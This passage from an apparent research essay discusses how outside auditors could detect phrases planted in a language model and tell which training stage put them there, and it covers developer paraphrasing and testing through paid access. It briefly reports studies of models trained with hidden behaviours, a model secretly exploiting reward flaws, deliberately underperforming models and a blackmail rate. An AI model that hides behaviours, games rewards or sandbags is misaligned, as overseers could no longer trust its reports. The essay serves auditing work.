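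The third step matters because planting often fails. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a collection of models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as promoting themselves. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of the relevant tests and exceed an ordinary model's rate by a clear margin. Only seven passed, so an auditor who found nothing in the other six might have been right.

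No published study seems to have carried out the whole procedure, even for phrases with no political content. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) probably comes closest. It trained Qwen3-14B on the same documents either before or after post-training. The documents described imaginary organisations and a concern for animal welfare. Both models came to treat the organisations as real. The model trained on the documents before post-training was only 5 percentage points more likely than a control to treat made-up names that weren't in the documents as real. For the model trained on them afterwards, the increase was about 30 points.

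So the stage of training can leave a mark that outsiders can measure. But Nutter and colleagues planted beliefs and behaviour, not phrases, and they didn't ask anyone to identify the stage without being told it. The mark may also come from the damage that this kind of late training does to a model, so a company that fine-tuned more carefully might not leave one.

Another possible test is to retrain a model on neutral answers and see how quickly a phrase disappears. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites evidence that behaviour from pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour from post-training. But work by Nutter and colleagues casts doubt on this test. They examined a model whose developers had added documents about good conduct late in pretraining. In a test that tempts models to commit blackmail, it did so 0% of the time before fine-tuning and 31.5% afterwards, not far below the control's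 37%. The planting experiment would show whether the speed of removal indicates which stage of training a phrase came from.

Planted phrases can affect one another. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated some codes four times in fine-tuning. The median exposure of these codes was 3.36 when every code appeared four times, but it reached the maximum when other codes appeared more often. Wei and colleagues found little interference between different kinds of text planted in pretraining. Until someone tests for interference between phrases, planting only a few in each model would be safer.

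That makes the experiment expensive, because measuring the auditors' error rate takes many trials. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the auditors attribute 16 of 20 phrases planted in post-training to post-training, and wrongly attribute 2 of 20 planted only in pretraining to it as well. The likelihood ratio for a finding of post-training would be 0.8/0.1, or 8. But with only 20 trials, the true rate of false alarms could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, and at 32% the ratio would be only 2.5. Even auditors who made no false alarms would need 59 independent trials to show with 95% confidence that their rate was below 5%.

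### Developers who paraphrase or filter

A company that expected such an audit could write its example answers in its own words, so that the model would defend the official position without using the official phrases. Rewording doesn't stop a model from learning the content. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies and could still extract the personal details. The audit would find more plain statements of the position, but not the phrases that tie them to official text.

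Word counts can also mislead in the other direction. Gong and Sun had a language model rewrite 50 paragraphs in slogan style without changing their claims. The rewritten versions scored higher on a keyword dictionary meant to measure how much the speakers cared about matters such as innovation. An investigator can reduce both problems by also comparing answers by meaning, as Barbero and colleagues did when they looked for reproduced training examples.

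Filtering leaves different signs depending on the stage of training at which it happens. If the base model completes a phrase as well as it completes the matched controls, but the chat model almost never uses the phrase, post-training has probably suppressed it. If the base model fails only on the official phrases, the company has probably filtered its corpus, as Tilde did.

### What an outsider can do with paid access

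Many companies sell access to a model without releasing its weights. An outsider can still test whether the model completes official phrases and uses them unprompted, date its knowledge with news questions, and run a lineage test that needs only its answers. The tense method usually can't be used because it needs a base model's probabilities.

Even the completion test is awkward to run on newer models. *Memorization Evidence*, which repeats Waight and colleagues' test on them, notes that Google's Gemini tended to comment on the Chinese text in English unless told to continue it directly. Some reasoning models used up their word limit before they began to answer. The researchers tried again with a higher limit and excluded refusals and any answers that were still empty. An audit should report these cases separately for official and control phrases, since a company may have trained its model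 to refuse one kind more than the other.

Hidden training is also hard to find through paid access. *AuditBench* describes two earlier blind tests. In one, three of four teams discovered that a model had secretly learned to exploit flaws in its reward system. In the other, auditors who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

An outsider can therefore show that a model favours an official phrase over its controls, and perhaps that the phrase is newer than the rest of the model's knowledge. Showing which stage of training was responsible is much harder. Comparing successive versions of a service may help. Pęzik and colleagues found that accuracy dropped at the same point, July 2024, for both the March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3 and its successor, V3.1. If one version used official phrases far more than the other, newer text would be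 an unlikely reason. A change in post-training or the system prompt would be more plausible, though DeepSeek could also have continued pretraining on older text.
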